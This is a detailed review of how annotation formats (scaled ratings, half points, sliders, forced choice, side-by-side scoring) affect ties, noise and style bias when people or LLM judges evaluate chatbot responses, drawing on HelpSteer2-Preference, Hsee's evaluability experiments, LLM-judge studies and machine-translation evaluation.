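Real annotators are imperfect, so suppose an annotator's impression of each response varies around its true quality with a standard deviation of half a point. The annotator rates a response by rounding this impression to the nearest available score, with 5 as the maximum. In a forced choice, the annotator picks the response that made the better impression.

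| Format | 3.6 against 4.4: better response wins | 3.6 against 4.4: tie | 3.6 against 4.4: worse response wins | 4.0 against 4.0: tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings in whole points | 63% | 32% | 4% | 52% |
| Ratings in half points | 78% | 15% | 7% | 27% |
| Forced choice | 87% | 0% | 13% | 0% |

Whole-point ratings discard useful information when they tie two unequal responses, because a forced choice would identify the better one nearly three-quarters of the time in those cases. But when the responses are equal, a forced choice always produces an arbitrary winner, while whole-point ratings do so about half the time. Which format does worse depends on how many pairs are equal.

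Rounding matters less when several people rate each response. Some annotators give the weaker response a 3 and some give the stronger one a 5, so the averages are about 3.6 and 4.4, even though no individual can give either score.

### Equal scores in HelpSteer2-Preference

The best-known evidence that human ratings miss differences comes from *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Three to five annotators judged each pair of responses. They saw both responses together and rated each for helpfulness and four other qualities, then said which was better and by how much on a scale from −3 to 3. The scale had no zero, or "equally good" option, so that annotators would have to choose and would look more closely at small differences.

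For each pair, the researchers kept the three most similar preferences, averaged them and rounded the result to a whole number. They dropped the 10% of pairs where even those three differed by more than two points. Since nobody could answer 0, an overall preference of 0 means the annotators disagreed about which response was better. For example, two people might have slightly preferred the first response and one the second.

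Among pairs with equal helpfulness scores, 45.5% still had an overall preference for one response. Yet 22% of all pairs had an overall preference of 0, and the researchers excluded these from training because they might add noise. The paper's other figures make it possible to reconstruct how the scores and preferences line up, as shares of all pairs:

| | No overall preference | One response preferred | Total |
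|---|---|---|---|
| Equal helpfulness scores | 14.6% | 12.2% | 26.8% |
| Unequal helpfulness scores | 7.4% | 65.8% | 73.2% |
| Total | 22.0% | 78.0% | 100% |

Equal scores are clearly informative. More than half of the pairs with equal scores had no overall preference, compared with about a tenth of those with unequal scores. In the table, each format also separates some pairs that the other ties. Comparison found a winner in 12.2% of pairs where the scores were equal, and the scores differed in 7.4% of pairs where the comparisons cancelled out.

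The 45.5% figure is weaker evidence of hidden differences than it looks, because the researchers' procedure can produce an overall preference even when annotators see no difference. The researchers read the figure as support for their hypothesis that comparison gives a finer separation. But they kept the three most similar answers for each pair, so any three matching answers became an overall preference. Suppose annotators who see no difference call one response slightly better at random. With three annotators, all three match in 25% of pairs. With four, at least three match in 62.5% of pairs, and with five, at least three always match.

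The guidelines also told annotators to prefer the shorter answer when two answers were tied in all other aspects, so annotators who followed this rule would choose the same response in a tied pair. A preference between two responses with equal helpfulness scores might also reflect correctness or verbosity, which annotators had scored separately. Some pairs in the 45.5% surely differed in ways that the helpfulness scores didn't capture, but we can't tell how many from this figure.

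The 22% also mixes responses that really were equal with responses that people ranked differently because their tastes differed. Although the form had no option for a tie, some annotators wrote in their explanations that the two responses were equal. By excluding the pairs where preferences cancelled out, the researchers partly restored the missing option, but they had to pay at least three people to find each tie.

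The filtering also explains most of the dataset's high agreement. Quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.489 for the raw preferences. It rose to 0.843 after the researchers kept the three most similar answers and dropped the pairs with large disagreements, and to 0.878 after they removed the pairs with no overall preference. They compare the last figure with 0.791 for the helpfulness ratings in *HelpSteer2*. But keeping the answers that agree best would raise kappa for any format, so the higher figure is weak evidence on whether people compare more reliably than they rate.

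Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected more than 40,000 further comparisons from human annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, again without a tie option. Overall preferences clustered around "better" for one response or the other on general, science and programming questions, but around zero on multilingual questions, as in the earlier dataset. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI, which supplied the annotators for the first three subjects, may train them to give stronger judgements. A different company supplied the multilingual annotators. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts may have been easier and produced more similar responses.

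Neither explanation fits all the data. Scale AI also supplied the annotators for the earlier dataset, where preferences clustered around zero. The programming prompts came from the same collection as the multilingual ones, yet produced decisive preferences. The share of near-zero preferences seems to depend on the task and perhaps on the annotators' training, so a figure such as 22% may not apply to another project.

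### An LLM judge that scores and compares

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports a much larger gap between the formats. In best-of-N selection, a system generates several responses to a prompt and a judge picks one to show the user. Landesberg used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with responses from several versions of the Llama language model. GPT-5, the judge, scored each response separately from 0 to 100. In a further test on 7,000 pairs, it also compared the responses directly and could answer A, B or tie.

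Scoring responses separately produced ties in 59.8% of pairs, compared with 3.9% for direct comparison. In 3,662 pairs, the scores were equal but the dataset's reference labels favoured one response. Direct comparison agreed with the reference labels on 78.5% of these pairs. Agreement was 66.3% when the labels rated the two responses close together and 94.1% when they rated them far apart.

GPT-5 used only about 20 of the available scores, so many of the ties must come from coarse scoring. But coarse scoring should mainly hide small differences, and GPT-5 also gave equal scores to some responses that the reference labels placed far apart. When it saw those responses together, it picked the better one almost every time. This suggests that GPT-5 also overlooked some differences when it saw only one response.

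Landesberg calls the reference labels proxies for true quality but does not say who or what produced them. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) used a nearly identical set of Chatbot Arena prompts and took its reference labels from GPT-5. If Landesberg's later study reused those labels, the 78.5% measures how well GPT-5's comparisons agree with other judgements by GPT-5, and both could favour longer or more confident answers. The result would still show that the scores had discarded a difference GPT-5 could detect, but people might not care about that difference.

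The judge also picked winners where the reference labels supported a tie. In about 520 pairs, both the scores and the reference labels were equal. GPT-5 called only about 270 ties across all 7,000 pairs in direct comparison, so it must have picked a winner in at least three-fifths of those 520. Tripathi and colleagues' LLM judges behaved similarly when both answers fully met the stated criterion and a tie was known to be correct. A judge that almost never calls a tie will detect real differences hidden by equal scores, but it will also pick winners when the answers are equally good.

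A preference can be consistent and still be wrong. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) changed only the volume of synthetic speech recordings. One LLM judge, SQ-LLM, gave the original and louder clips identical quality scores, but favoured the louder clip when it compared them directly. The other four judges that could compare clips also favoured the louder one. The equal scores were right here, because raising the volume doesn't improve the speech itself. Human listeners also preferred louder clips, so having people make the comparison would not have removed the error.

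Comparing responses more doesn't always lead to better selection either. Landesberg tested the formats on full sets of four responses and measured how much of the possible improvement over random selection each format achieved. For GPT-5, separate scoring achieved 79.8% and comparing every pair achieved 68.6%. For the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, they achieved 26.2% and 12.3%. These tests used only 40 and 100 prompts, so the sizes of the gaps are uncertain, but the results make it hard to conclude that a lower tie rate means better judgements.

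Direct comparison doesn't guarantee few ties either. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) used 13,952 comparisons of written arguments. Human annotators called a tie 14% to 18% of the time, depending on the quality they were judging. Twelve language models then made the same kinds of comparison. Mistral-7B, a small model, called a tie up to 92% of the time when prompted to reason step by step. Larger models called fewer ties. When the prompt included worked examples, the models that had called many ties called far fewer but tended to favour one of the two arguments. An LLM judge's tie rate can therefore depend more on the model and prompt than on the responses.

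### What predicts draws between chatbots

Votes on public chatbot websites provide some evidence about when people see no difference between responses. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed three datasets from Chatbot Arena and its spin-offs for web search and images, the largest with 106,000 votes. Between 30% and 40% of the votes in each dataset were draws. The usual rating systems treat a draw as evidence that two models are equally able, and move their ratings closer together. Tang and colleagues suspected that draws depend more on the question than on whether the models are equally able.

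In one study, GPT-4.1 scored 3,000 users' questions from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely for the easiest questions and 35% more likely for the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings had almost no effect on how often users chose a draw, except that draws were slightly rarer for the most unequally matched models. In most cases, rating systems predicted later votes slightly better when they ignored draws.

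This supports the idea that many ties are real, and suggests that they are most trustworthy on easy factual questions, where accuracy ratings are likely to produce them. For example, almost any two current models will correctly say who discovered penicillin, so a tie is the right result for that question even if one model is much better at harder ones. However, users may also call a tie on an easy question because they don't bother to look for a difference, and we can't tell from the votes when this has happened.

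*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* suggests that ties instead depend on how closely matched the models are. Among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, ties were more common when the votes were more evenly split, with a correlation of −0.575 between the tie rate and the winner's margin. However, Tang and colleagues measured closeness by overall ratings, while this study used the votes between the two particular models. A strong correlation across averages can also be a poor guide to individual votes, and even among closely matched models, most votes named a winner.

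Two models can also appear tied because too few people voted. If one model wins 56% of the votes that aren't ties, a researcher needs about 730 such votes for a 90% chance of detecting the difference. With 100, the models may look equal. Ties on individual pairs of responses are a separate problem, but both lead to the mistake of treating the lack of a clear winner as proof of equality.

### Finer scales, sliders and more tie options

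A finer scale reduces rounding, so scores reflect more of the real difference in quality but also more of the annotator's random variation. In the example with qualities of 3.6 and 4.4, half points cut the tie rate from 32% to 15%. They also cut the tie rate for two equal responses from 52% to 27%, because random variation more often leads the annotator to give them different scores.

A finer scale also helps only if judges use it. In Landesberg's study, GPT-5 used only about a fifth of the 101 possible scores. When Landesberg had a judge score each response five times and averaged the scores, the share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%. But choosing by average score found the best of four responses only slightly more often, 51.4% of the time compared with 48.4%.

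Sliders take the idea further by letting annotators choose any point on a line. In *Baby Bear*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2024) had people judge how positive 100 product reviews were, using a seven-point scale, a slider from 0 to 100, or a blank line that they clicked. Ten people rated each review in each format. The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when most of the variation in scores comes from the reviews rather than the annotators.

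| Format | Intraclass correlation | Correlation with the reviewers' own star ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-point scale | 0.74 | 0.881 |
| Slider | 0.74 | 0.881 |
| Click on a blank line | 0.64 | 0.877 |

The slider was no less reliable than the seven-point scale, so annotators can apparently give finer scores without becoming less consistent. It was no more accurate, though this is partly a limit of the test. Star ratings have only five levels, so they can't show whether a slider captures differences within a level. Han and colleagues also note that the slider's starting position may bias the scores.

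Exact ties almost disappear with a slider, as they do with averaged scores, so the developer again needs a margin within which two scores count as tied. A difference between 70 and 71 probably means nothing. The developer could choose the margin by having annotators rate some responses twice and checking how much their scores change. If the same response often moves by five points, a five-point gap between two different responses is weak evidence that one is better.

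Separate "both good" and "both bad" options let a developer see which tied pairs contain usable responses, but they don't reveal differences that an annotator has missed or rounded away. They also don't cover pairs in which each response is better in a different respect. *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* deals with some of these pairs by asking about one quality at a time. It also gives annotators a flag for problems such as a cut-off response or an ambiguous prompt, so that they don't have to record these as ties.

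Instructions for breaking ties also need care. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* has annotators judge correctness first, and consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only if the responses are otherwise tied. That is reasonable for judging overall quality, but if two answers about penicillin are both correct and the annotator picks the more fluent one, the recorded preference doesn't show that they tied on accuracy. A developer who wants to measure accuracy would have to record that tie separately, before asking which answer reads better.

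## What annotators attend to when responses are judged separately or side by side

If the premise about attention is right, annotators should stay closer to the stated criterion when they judge responses separately than when they compare them directly. Psychologists have studied a similar question since the early 1990s by having people judge products, job candidates and dispute settlements, either alone or next to an alternative. People attend to different things in the two situations, but they often judge an option more superficially when they see it alone.

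### Two second-hand dictionaries

For Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, 116 students imagined that they were music majors looking for a used music dictionary and planning to spend between $10 and $50. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both and said how much they would pay for each, which Hsee calls joint evaluation. The others saw only one of them, which is separate evaluation. Their average prices were:

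| | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| Separate evaluation | $24 | $20 |
| Joint evaluation | $19 | $27 |

The $4 gap in the first row could be due to chance (p = 0.1), but the reversal between the rows is highly significant. Hsee found another reversal with two candidates for a programming job, one with high grades and little experience and the other with lower grades and seven times the experience. Students who saw only one candidate offered $32,700 if it was the first and $26,800 if it was the second. Students who saw both offered $31,200 to the first and $33,200 to the second.

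Every student answered with an amount of money, so neither condition was a direct ranking. In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) distinguish the evaluation scale (the kind of answer people give) from the evaluation mode (whether they see the options together). Comparisons of annotation formats often change both at once, with annotators scoring single responses in one format and choosing between two in the other. But annotators can also score two responses side by side, as they did for *HelpSteer2-Preference*.

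Scoring two responses one after the other falls between judging them separately and judging them side by side. Hsee and colleagues treat evaluation as purely separate only when each person sees a single option, because someone judging a second option may remember the first and compare them.

### Why some qualities need a comparison

Hsee's evaluability hypothesis is that attributes which are hard to evaluate alone have more influence in joint evaluation than in separate evaluation. An attribute is easy to evaluate if the judge knows enough about its usual values to say how good a particular value is. Most students don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but they all know that a torn cover is a defect. Hsee argues that the cover therefore determines the price people put on a dictionary when they see only one, and that the number of entries starts to matter when they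 see two.

Hsee and colleagues tested this directly by varying what people knew. They asked 294 students to rate an applicant's potential from 0 to 10 based on a score in an unfamiliar exam. Each student saw only one score.

| What students knew about the exam | Score of 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that higher is better | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| The average is 1,250 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
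| Scores run from 1,100 to 1,400 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 8.3 |

Students who had no background information rated the worst and best possible scores nearly the same. Those who knew the average could tell good scores from bad ones, but not a good score from an excellent one. Only those who knew the range distinguished all four scores.

Background information can also remove a reversal. In another of Hsee's experiments, 202 students priced two CD changers, one that held 5 discs and had very low distortion and one that held 20 discs and had more distortion. Students who saw only one changer offered $212 for the 5-disc model and $256 for the 20-disc model, while those who saw both offered $228 and $204. Other students, who learned the range of distortion ratings on the market, offered more for the low-distortion model in both cases, by about $45 when they saw one changer and $36 when they saw both.

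An annotator who doesn't know when Fleming discovered penicillin will find the year in an answer hard to judge on its own, like the number of entries in the dictionary. Tone is more like the cover, because anyone can tell whether a single answer sounds confident. When annotators can't judge the facts, separate evaluation may therefore increase the influence of style, which is the opposite of what the premise predicts.

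The analogy is limited because nobody told Hsee's students to ignore the cover, whereas annotators rating accuracy are told to ignore tone. An annotator who follows that instruction but can't check the year should give both answers similar scores, like the students who knew nothing about the exam. The result is then a false tie, even though one answer has the wrong year, rather than a preference for the more confident answer.

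The CD changer example suggests that annotators don't necessarily need a second response to judge an error. A reference answer, or time to look up the date, would make the error just as easy to judge when the response is shown alone. A scoring guide that describes each point on the scale might provide some of the same help.

Separate evaluation works better for flaws that are obvious on their own. In one experiment in Hsee (1998), people judged a dinnerware set of 24 intact pieces more favourably than a set with 31 intact pieces and a few broken ones when they saw the sets separately, but preferred the larger set when they saw them side by side. Similarly, suppose a chatbot answer adds several correct facts and one glaring error to a shorter answer. Separate accuracy ratings might punish the error more heavily, while a direct comparison would draw attention to the extra facts.

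Hsee's 1998 finding that people rate the lesser option higher when they see the options separately seems to replicate. *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (SIPS, 2025), a summary of a psychology conference talk, reports that a repeat of the study with 403 participants found this effect again. Support for the opposite preference when people saw the options side by side was weaker. *On preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (Sunstein, 2018) describes similar reversals outside shopping, in politics and law.

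### When comparison exaggerates a difference

Comparison can also make people care about a difference that would hardly affect them otherwise. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, asked 249 students to imagine that they had published a book of poems and to rate from 1 to 9 how happy they would be with a given number of sales. Students who saw all the possible outcomes together gave average ratings of 3.3 for 80 sales, 6.3 for 160 and 8.5 for 240. Among students who saw only one outcome, the averages were much closer together, at 7.1, 7.6 and 7.9.

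In *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, Anvari, Olsen and colleagues repeated two of the experiments and found the poem-book effect again. *Distinction Bias*, FORRT's entry in a database of replications, records their overall results as mixed.

An annotator comparing two correct answers could exaggerate a difference in length or warmth in the same way. Most people who use a chatbot see only one answer, so they might never notice the difference that decided the comparison. A developer who wants to know how satisfied users will be therefore has some reason to prefer separate ratings. Factual accuracy is different, because a wrong dose in a medical answer is dangerous whether or not the reader sees another answer.

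### Rewriting the weaker answer in a better style

The most direct evidence on distractor features comes from LLM judges. Tripathi and colleagues call a judge distracted if a change in style alters its verdict even though the response still meets the stated criterion equally well. Their test of matched answers showed that LLM judges rarely declare ties in direct comparisons. They also tested whether a change in style could reverse a judge's existing preference.

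The second experiment used answers to the open-ended questions in MT-Bench. Four LLM judges each gave a preference between two answers. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote the answer the judge had not preferred to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering, with instructions not to change the facts or correct any mistakes. One original answer wrongly gave the number of passengers who boarded a bus as 15 instead of 38. The assertive version read "It is indisputable that 15 people boarded the bus at the terminal."

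The judge then assessed the pair again. Tripathi and colleagues counted a flip if the judge now favoured the rewritten answer. For direct comparison, each judge saw every pair in both orders to reduce the effect of position. For scoring, the judge rated each answer separately from 1 to 7. The table shows the average share of preferences that flipped, with the range across the four judges in brackets.

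| Change to the less-preferred answer | Direct comparison | Inferred from scores |
|---|---|---|
| More assertive | 35.5% (25.5–42.5%) | 9.0% (7.0–11.0%) |
| Wordier | 35.2% (31.0–39.0%) | 9.3% (8.0–12.0%) |
| More flattering | 34.9% (32.0–37.5%) | 9.7% (7.5–10.5%) |

Direct comparisons flipped nearly four times as often, and the gap was large for every judge and every kind of rewrite. Larger models were not clearly more resistant. Averaged over the three rewrites, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model flipped 37.8% of its direct comparisons and the 3-billion-parameter model flipped 32.8%. Among the Qwen models, the smaller one flipped more.

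Some of these flips may have been reasonable, since a more polite answer to an open-ended question can be a better one. Tripathi and colleagues say that on MT-Bench they measured how style changed the judges' behaviour, not how accurate the judges were. Any rewrite might also change the result of a close comparison, and testing paraphrases with no added style would show how often that happens.

### Did the scores ignore style, or ignore most changes?

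Style can affect scores even when the flip rate is low. If a judge scores two answers 6 and 4, and an assertive rewrite of the second raises its score to 5, the inferred preference stays the same.

Preferences inferred from a judge's scores might also flip less often because the scores respond weakly to any change. Suppose that improving the quality of the less-preferred answer would flip 70% of direct comparisons but only 18% of preferences inferred from scores. Both formats would then respond to a real improvement about twice as often as to a change in style, so scores would be no better at distinguishing quality from style even though they flip less often.

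Tripathi and colleagues' test with formatting instructions rules out the extreme version of this explanation. For each prompt, they had one answer that followed all three instructions and others that broke one, two or three of them. They then made the flawed answers more assertive. Before this change, the two larger judges could usually identify the compliant answer in either format. Afterwards, the accuracy of direct comparisons fell sharply, especially when the flawed answer broke only one or two instructions. The accuracy of the scores barely changed, which shows that they still reflected a real flaw despite the assertive tone.

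But the test covers a case that suits separate scoring, because a judge can check whether an answer has exactly three paragraphs without seeing another answer. Nobody ran an equivalent check on MT-Bench by improving the content of the less-preferred answers to see whether their scores changed. Insensitive scores remain a plausible explanation for part of the 9% figure, particularly since GPT-5's separate scores in Landesberg's study did not reflect some large differences.

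Rounding may not explain the figure, however. If Tripathi and colleagues used probability-averaged scores here, the scores could in principle reflect small changes, but it would still be unclear whether the judge detected them.

The experiment also had no human judges. Tripathi and colleagues note earlier findings that people are drawn to assertive text too, but those findings don't show that rating responses separately would protect people as well as it seems to protect these models.

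### Cycles and third options

If style counts for more in some comparisons than in others, the resulting preferences can contradict each other. Suppose answer A is slightly more fluent than B, and B slightly more fluent than C, but C is slightly more accurate than B, and B slightly more accurate than A. A judge who can't see the small differences in accuracy might prefer A to B and B to C on fluency. But the difference in accuracy between A and C is big enough to notice, so the judge prefers C to A. These preferences are intransitive, so no ranking of the three answers fits them all.

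In an appendix, Tripathi and colleagues looked for intransitive preferences in UltraFeedback, a dataset with several AI responses to each prompt. They found them in 10.8% of samples with Llama 3 8B as the judge and 7.6% with the larger Llama 3 70B. When the judges assessed only instruction following, the figures were 8.5% and 6.0%. Picking every winner at random would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, so these judges were much more consistent than random choice but still contradicted themselves fairly often.

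Preferences inferred from scores can't form a cycle, but they can still be wrong. For example, a judge that scored every answer by its length would consistently prefer longer answers, even when the longer answer was worse.

Tripathi and colleagues also tested whether a third response could change judges' preference between two others. The same judges ranked responses A, B and C, and then A, B and D. If the ranking of A against B depends only on those two responses, replacing C with D should not change it.

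| LLM judge | Order of A and B reversed, third response shown last | Order of A and B reversed, third response shown first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.1% | 13.5% |

The third response had a larger effect when it came first, perhaps because the judge then read A and B with it in mind. Some of the reversals probably involved responses so close in quality that any change to the prompt could have reordered them. Developers who collect only pairwise comparisons avoid the influence of a third response, but those who have annotators rank larger sets, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, may not.

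The set of options also affects people's preferences. In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations With Multiple Alternatives* (2017), adding a third option changed the reversal between joint and separate evaluation. The kind of answer people give may matter too. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences* proposes that naming a price makes people think of an outside standard, such as what similar goods cost, so the other options affect them less than when they choose between options. A clear scoring guide could give annotators a similar standard, even when they see several responses at once.

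### Misleading pairs and ordinary pairs

Whether a comparison distracts a judge may depend on the responses. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested LLM judges on two datasets with human preference labels. LLMBar-Adversarial has 319 pairs in which one response follows the instruction and the other doesn't but looks better. MT-Bench has ordinary pairs, not designed to mislead. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human label.

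| LLM judge | Misleading pairs: separate scores | Misleading pairs: direct comparison | Ordinary pairs: separate scores | Ordinary pairs: direct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52% | 36% | 52% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 68% | 62% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 55% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 52% | 69% |

All four judges did better with separate scores on the misleading pairs and with direct comparison on the ordinary ones. The advantage of separate scores on misleading pairs was 16 points for GPT-3.5 but only 2 for GPT-4o, so it may be small or absent in today's much stronger models. The larger judges that Tripathi and colleagues tested showed no such improvement, although they were open models from other companies.

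Part of the gap on ordinary pairs probably comes from ties. On MT-Bench, Jeong and colleagues used the judges' raw scores, and equal scores cannot match a human preference for one response. On the misleading pairs, they used probability-weighted scores, which almost never tie. Separate scoring could therefore do better on MT-Bench with a finer scale.

Taken at face value, the figures suggest that separate scoring would do better overall only if misleading pairs made up more than about a third of the data for GPT-4o mini, or about nine-tenths for GPT-4o. Finer scores on the ordinary pairs would lower both thresholds. Misleading pairs are presumably rare in most datasets, but they may become more common as developers train models to produce responses that judges like.

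Jeong and colleagues then looked at why direct comparison failed. They asked a judge to explain the strengths and weaknesses of each response before choosing, and read the explanations for 100 wrong verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the response it then chose, but gave the flaw too little weight.

To correct this, they had the judge analyse each response without seeing the other, then compare the two with both analyses available. On the misleading pairs, this raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 68% to 78%, the same as when it scored the responses separately. When the judge wrote the same kind of analyses with both responses in view, its accuracy was only 69%, so the improvement came from separating the responses rather than from the extra analysis.

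This is the best evidence for the premise about attention, at least for LLM judges, because it changes little except whether the judge sees the other response. But it supports only a limited version of the premise, since GPT-4o did equally well with either kind of analysis. On ordinary pairs, GPT-4o mini's accuracy with separate analyses was 64%, between its accuracy with separate scores and with plain direct comparison. Human annotators could similarly note the errors in each response before seeing the other, but the result for LLM judges doesn't show whether this would help them.

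### Scoring with both responses in view

Hsee found that comparison gives people a way to judge unfamiliar attributes, even when they answer on a scale. In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) found something similar in LLM judges. They collected AI responses in 47 language varieties and had native speakers rate them from 1 to 5 on one of four qualities, such as fluency or factual accuracy in a local context. Eight LLM judges then rated about 1,770 pairs of these responses. In one condition a judge saw a single response, and in the other it saw both responses to a prompt and scored each.

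In both conditions, the researchers inferred a win, loss or tie from the judges' two scores instead of asking for a preference, so the conditions used the same scale and differed only in whether judges saw the responses separately or together. Inferred preferences matched the human ones 41% of the time on average when judges saw the responses separately, and 57% of the time when they saw both. Agreement rose for all eight judges, by between 10 and 18 percentage points. Even with both responses in view, there was still a lot of disagreement over the three possible outcomes.

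The individual scores also became more accurate. Whitehouse and colleagues measured this with macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies responses at each of the five grades. It rose from about 27 to 36 out of 100. The second response therefore helped the judge decide what grade each response deserved, as well as break ties.

Neither graded examples nor scoring guides helped judges as much as seeing a second response. Showing judges three graded examples barely changed the average accuracy of inferred preferences. Detailed scoring guides helped more when judges saw one response than when they saw two, as the evaluability hypothesis would predict if a guide helps judges tell how good an isolated response is. But the guides raised preference accuracy for single responses by only 2.5 points on average, compared with about 15 for adding a second response.

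These results conflict with the idea that judges generally do better when they see responses separately, though not directly with Tripathi and colleagues' experiment, because nobody rewrote the MENLO responses to be misleading. Ordinary responses often differ in ways relevant to the criterion, and a judge that notices these differences will usually do better. A judge scoring two responses side by side may also be less easily distracted than one choosing between them, but neither experiment compared those two formats.

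MENLO has a weakness as a test of separate versus side-by-side judging because its human annotators also scored responses with both in view. Their labels reflect whatever people notice or exaggerate when comparing responses, which gives a judge that sees both an advantage if it notices or exaggerates the same things. Labels from people who rated each response separately might have favoured separate judging. Only a check independent of both formats, such as responses with known errors, could show which scores were closer to the truth.

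## When scores from separate judgements can be compared

Whether the difference between two separate ratings is meaningful depends on who gave them, when they gave them, and how much each rating would change if the same person gave it again. A simple model shows when subtracting ratings works better than asking people to compare the responses directly.

### What a rating contains

Suppose an annotator's rating of a response is

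rating = a + b × q + e

The response's quality is q, or its accuracy if that is what the annotator is rating. The offset a is high for a generous annotator and low for a harsh one. The stretch b is how many points apart the annotator scores two responses whose quality differs by one point. The noise e is the part of the score that would change if the annotator rated the response again. It averages zero and has variance s².

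When one annotator rates two responses, the difference between the ratings is

b × (q₁ − q₂) + (e₁ − e₂)

Subtracting one score from the other cancels the offset but not the noise. If the two errors are independent, their variances add up to 2s². The stretch affects only the size of the gap, which matters when measuring how strong a preference is. A one-point gap from someone who uses only 3 and 4 may mean as much as a three-point gap from someone who uses the whole scale.

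When different annotators rate the two responses, the difference between the scores also includes the difference between the annotators' offsets, a₁ − a₂. Suppose one response is better by half a point, every annotator has a stretch of 1, and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of half a point. Suppose also that scores aren't rounded, so rounding creates no ties. If one annotator rates both responses, the better one gets the higher score 76% of the time.

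Now suppose two annotators rate one response each, and one of them is half a point more generous. The better response wins 92% of the time if the generous annotator rates it, but only 50% of the time if the other annotator does, because the offset then exactly cancels the real difference. With random assignment, the better response wins 71% of the time on average. A gap of 1.35 points, like the one between the harshest and most generous annotators' averages in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, would reduce this to 56%.

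### When a direct comparison is more precise

In a direct comparison, the annotator forms a single impression of the gap, which is q₁ − q₂ plus noise with a variance of t². With a stretch of 1, the comparison is more precise than subtracting one annotator's ratings if

t² < s² + s²

If people compare two responses by privately scoring each one and subtracting, neither format has an advantage. Direct comparison may work better when the responses share material. If two answers about penicillin give the same account of the mould on Fleming's dish, someone comparing them can ignore it, while someone rating each answer has to decide twice how much credit it deserves. But direct comparison may also work worse, because a second response can draw attention to something irrelevant.

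In the example above, the two rating variances add up to 0.5, and the ratings identify the better response 76% of the time. A direct comparison with a noise variance of 0.25 identifies it 84% of the time. If differences in tone sway the annotator in different directions from pair to pair, the comparison's noise variance might be 1, and its accuracy would then be 69%, lower than that of the ratings. The condition covers only this kind of noise, not a bias that all the annotators share.

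The errors in two ratings from the same person may also be correlated. With a correlation of ρ, the variance of the difference is 2s²(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.5 would leave each rating as noisy as before, but half of the noise would cancel in the difference. The variance in the example would halve, to 0.25, and the ratings would then match the more precise comparison at 84%.

### Drift, crowding and what is on the screen

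An annotator's offset can change during a session. Someone who becomes stricter by a hundredth of a point with each response will be half a point stricter after 50, which is enough to hide the difference in the example. If the developer shuffles the responses, drift adds noise instead of consistently favouring the earlier one. If the annotator rates both responses in quick succession, drift has almost no effect on the comparison.

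The ratings that workers changed in Kiritchenko and Mohammad's retest imply that one person's ratings have a noise standard deviation of at least 0.55 points on the nine-point scale. Workers changed more ratings when more time had passed. That could be drift, but workers who rated a word again after a few minutes may have remembered their first answer.

Crowding at the top of the scale is harder to correct. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023) had crowd workers judge the completeness of answers to questions about news articles, using four labels from "missing all" to "complete". Workers chose "complete" 67% of the time overall and 81% of the time for GPT-4's answers. If the labels for two GPT-4 answers were independent, both would be "complete" in about two-thirds of pairs. Many of those ties may be correct, but there is no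 way to tell which ones from the labels alone.

The model fails here because a rating can't exceed the top score. Suppose the top score is 5, two responses have qualities of 4.6 and 5, and the annotator's offset adds half a point. Both responses get a 5, and subtracting the offset afterwards gives both 4.5, so the difference is still lost. Direct comparison avoids this problem because it has no top score.

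Showing both responses on one screen should make the errors in their ratings more alike. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) tested this with professional translators in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*. In two formats, the translators marked translation errors, which a formula turned into a score. They saw one translation at a time in the first format and two side by side in the second. In a third format, they only said which of two translations was better or that the two were about the same. The same three people judged each translation in every format. The researchers converted all results into wins, losses and ties before measuring agreement.

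| | One at a time, marking errors | Side by side, marking errors | Side by side, ranking only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (alpha), Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement (alpha), English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese to English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English to German | 7% | 12% | 16% |

Seeing translations side by side also made error marking far more consistent. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, translators marked it the same way 67% of the time when they saw both together, and 24% when they saw one at a time. Marking a shared error in only one translation creates a false difference between the two. Such differences may explain why judging translations separately produced the fewest ties, although the argument for separate ratings predicts the opposite. Error scores are also fine-grained, so they rarely match by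 chance.

Direct ranking barely improved agreement over separate scoring. For English to German, scoring two translations together improved it more. Some of the improvement may be due to experience, because the translators did the separate scoring in 2023 and the rest in 2024. Their error marking also became more consistent for translations they never saw together.

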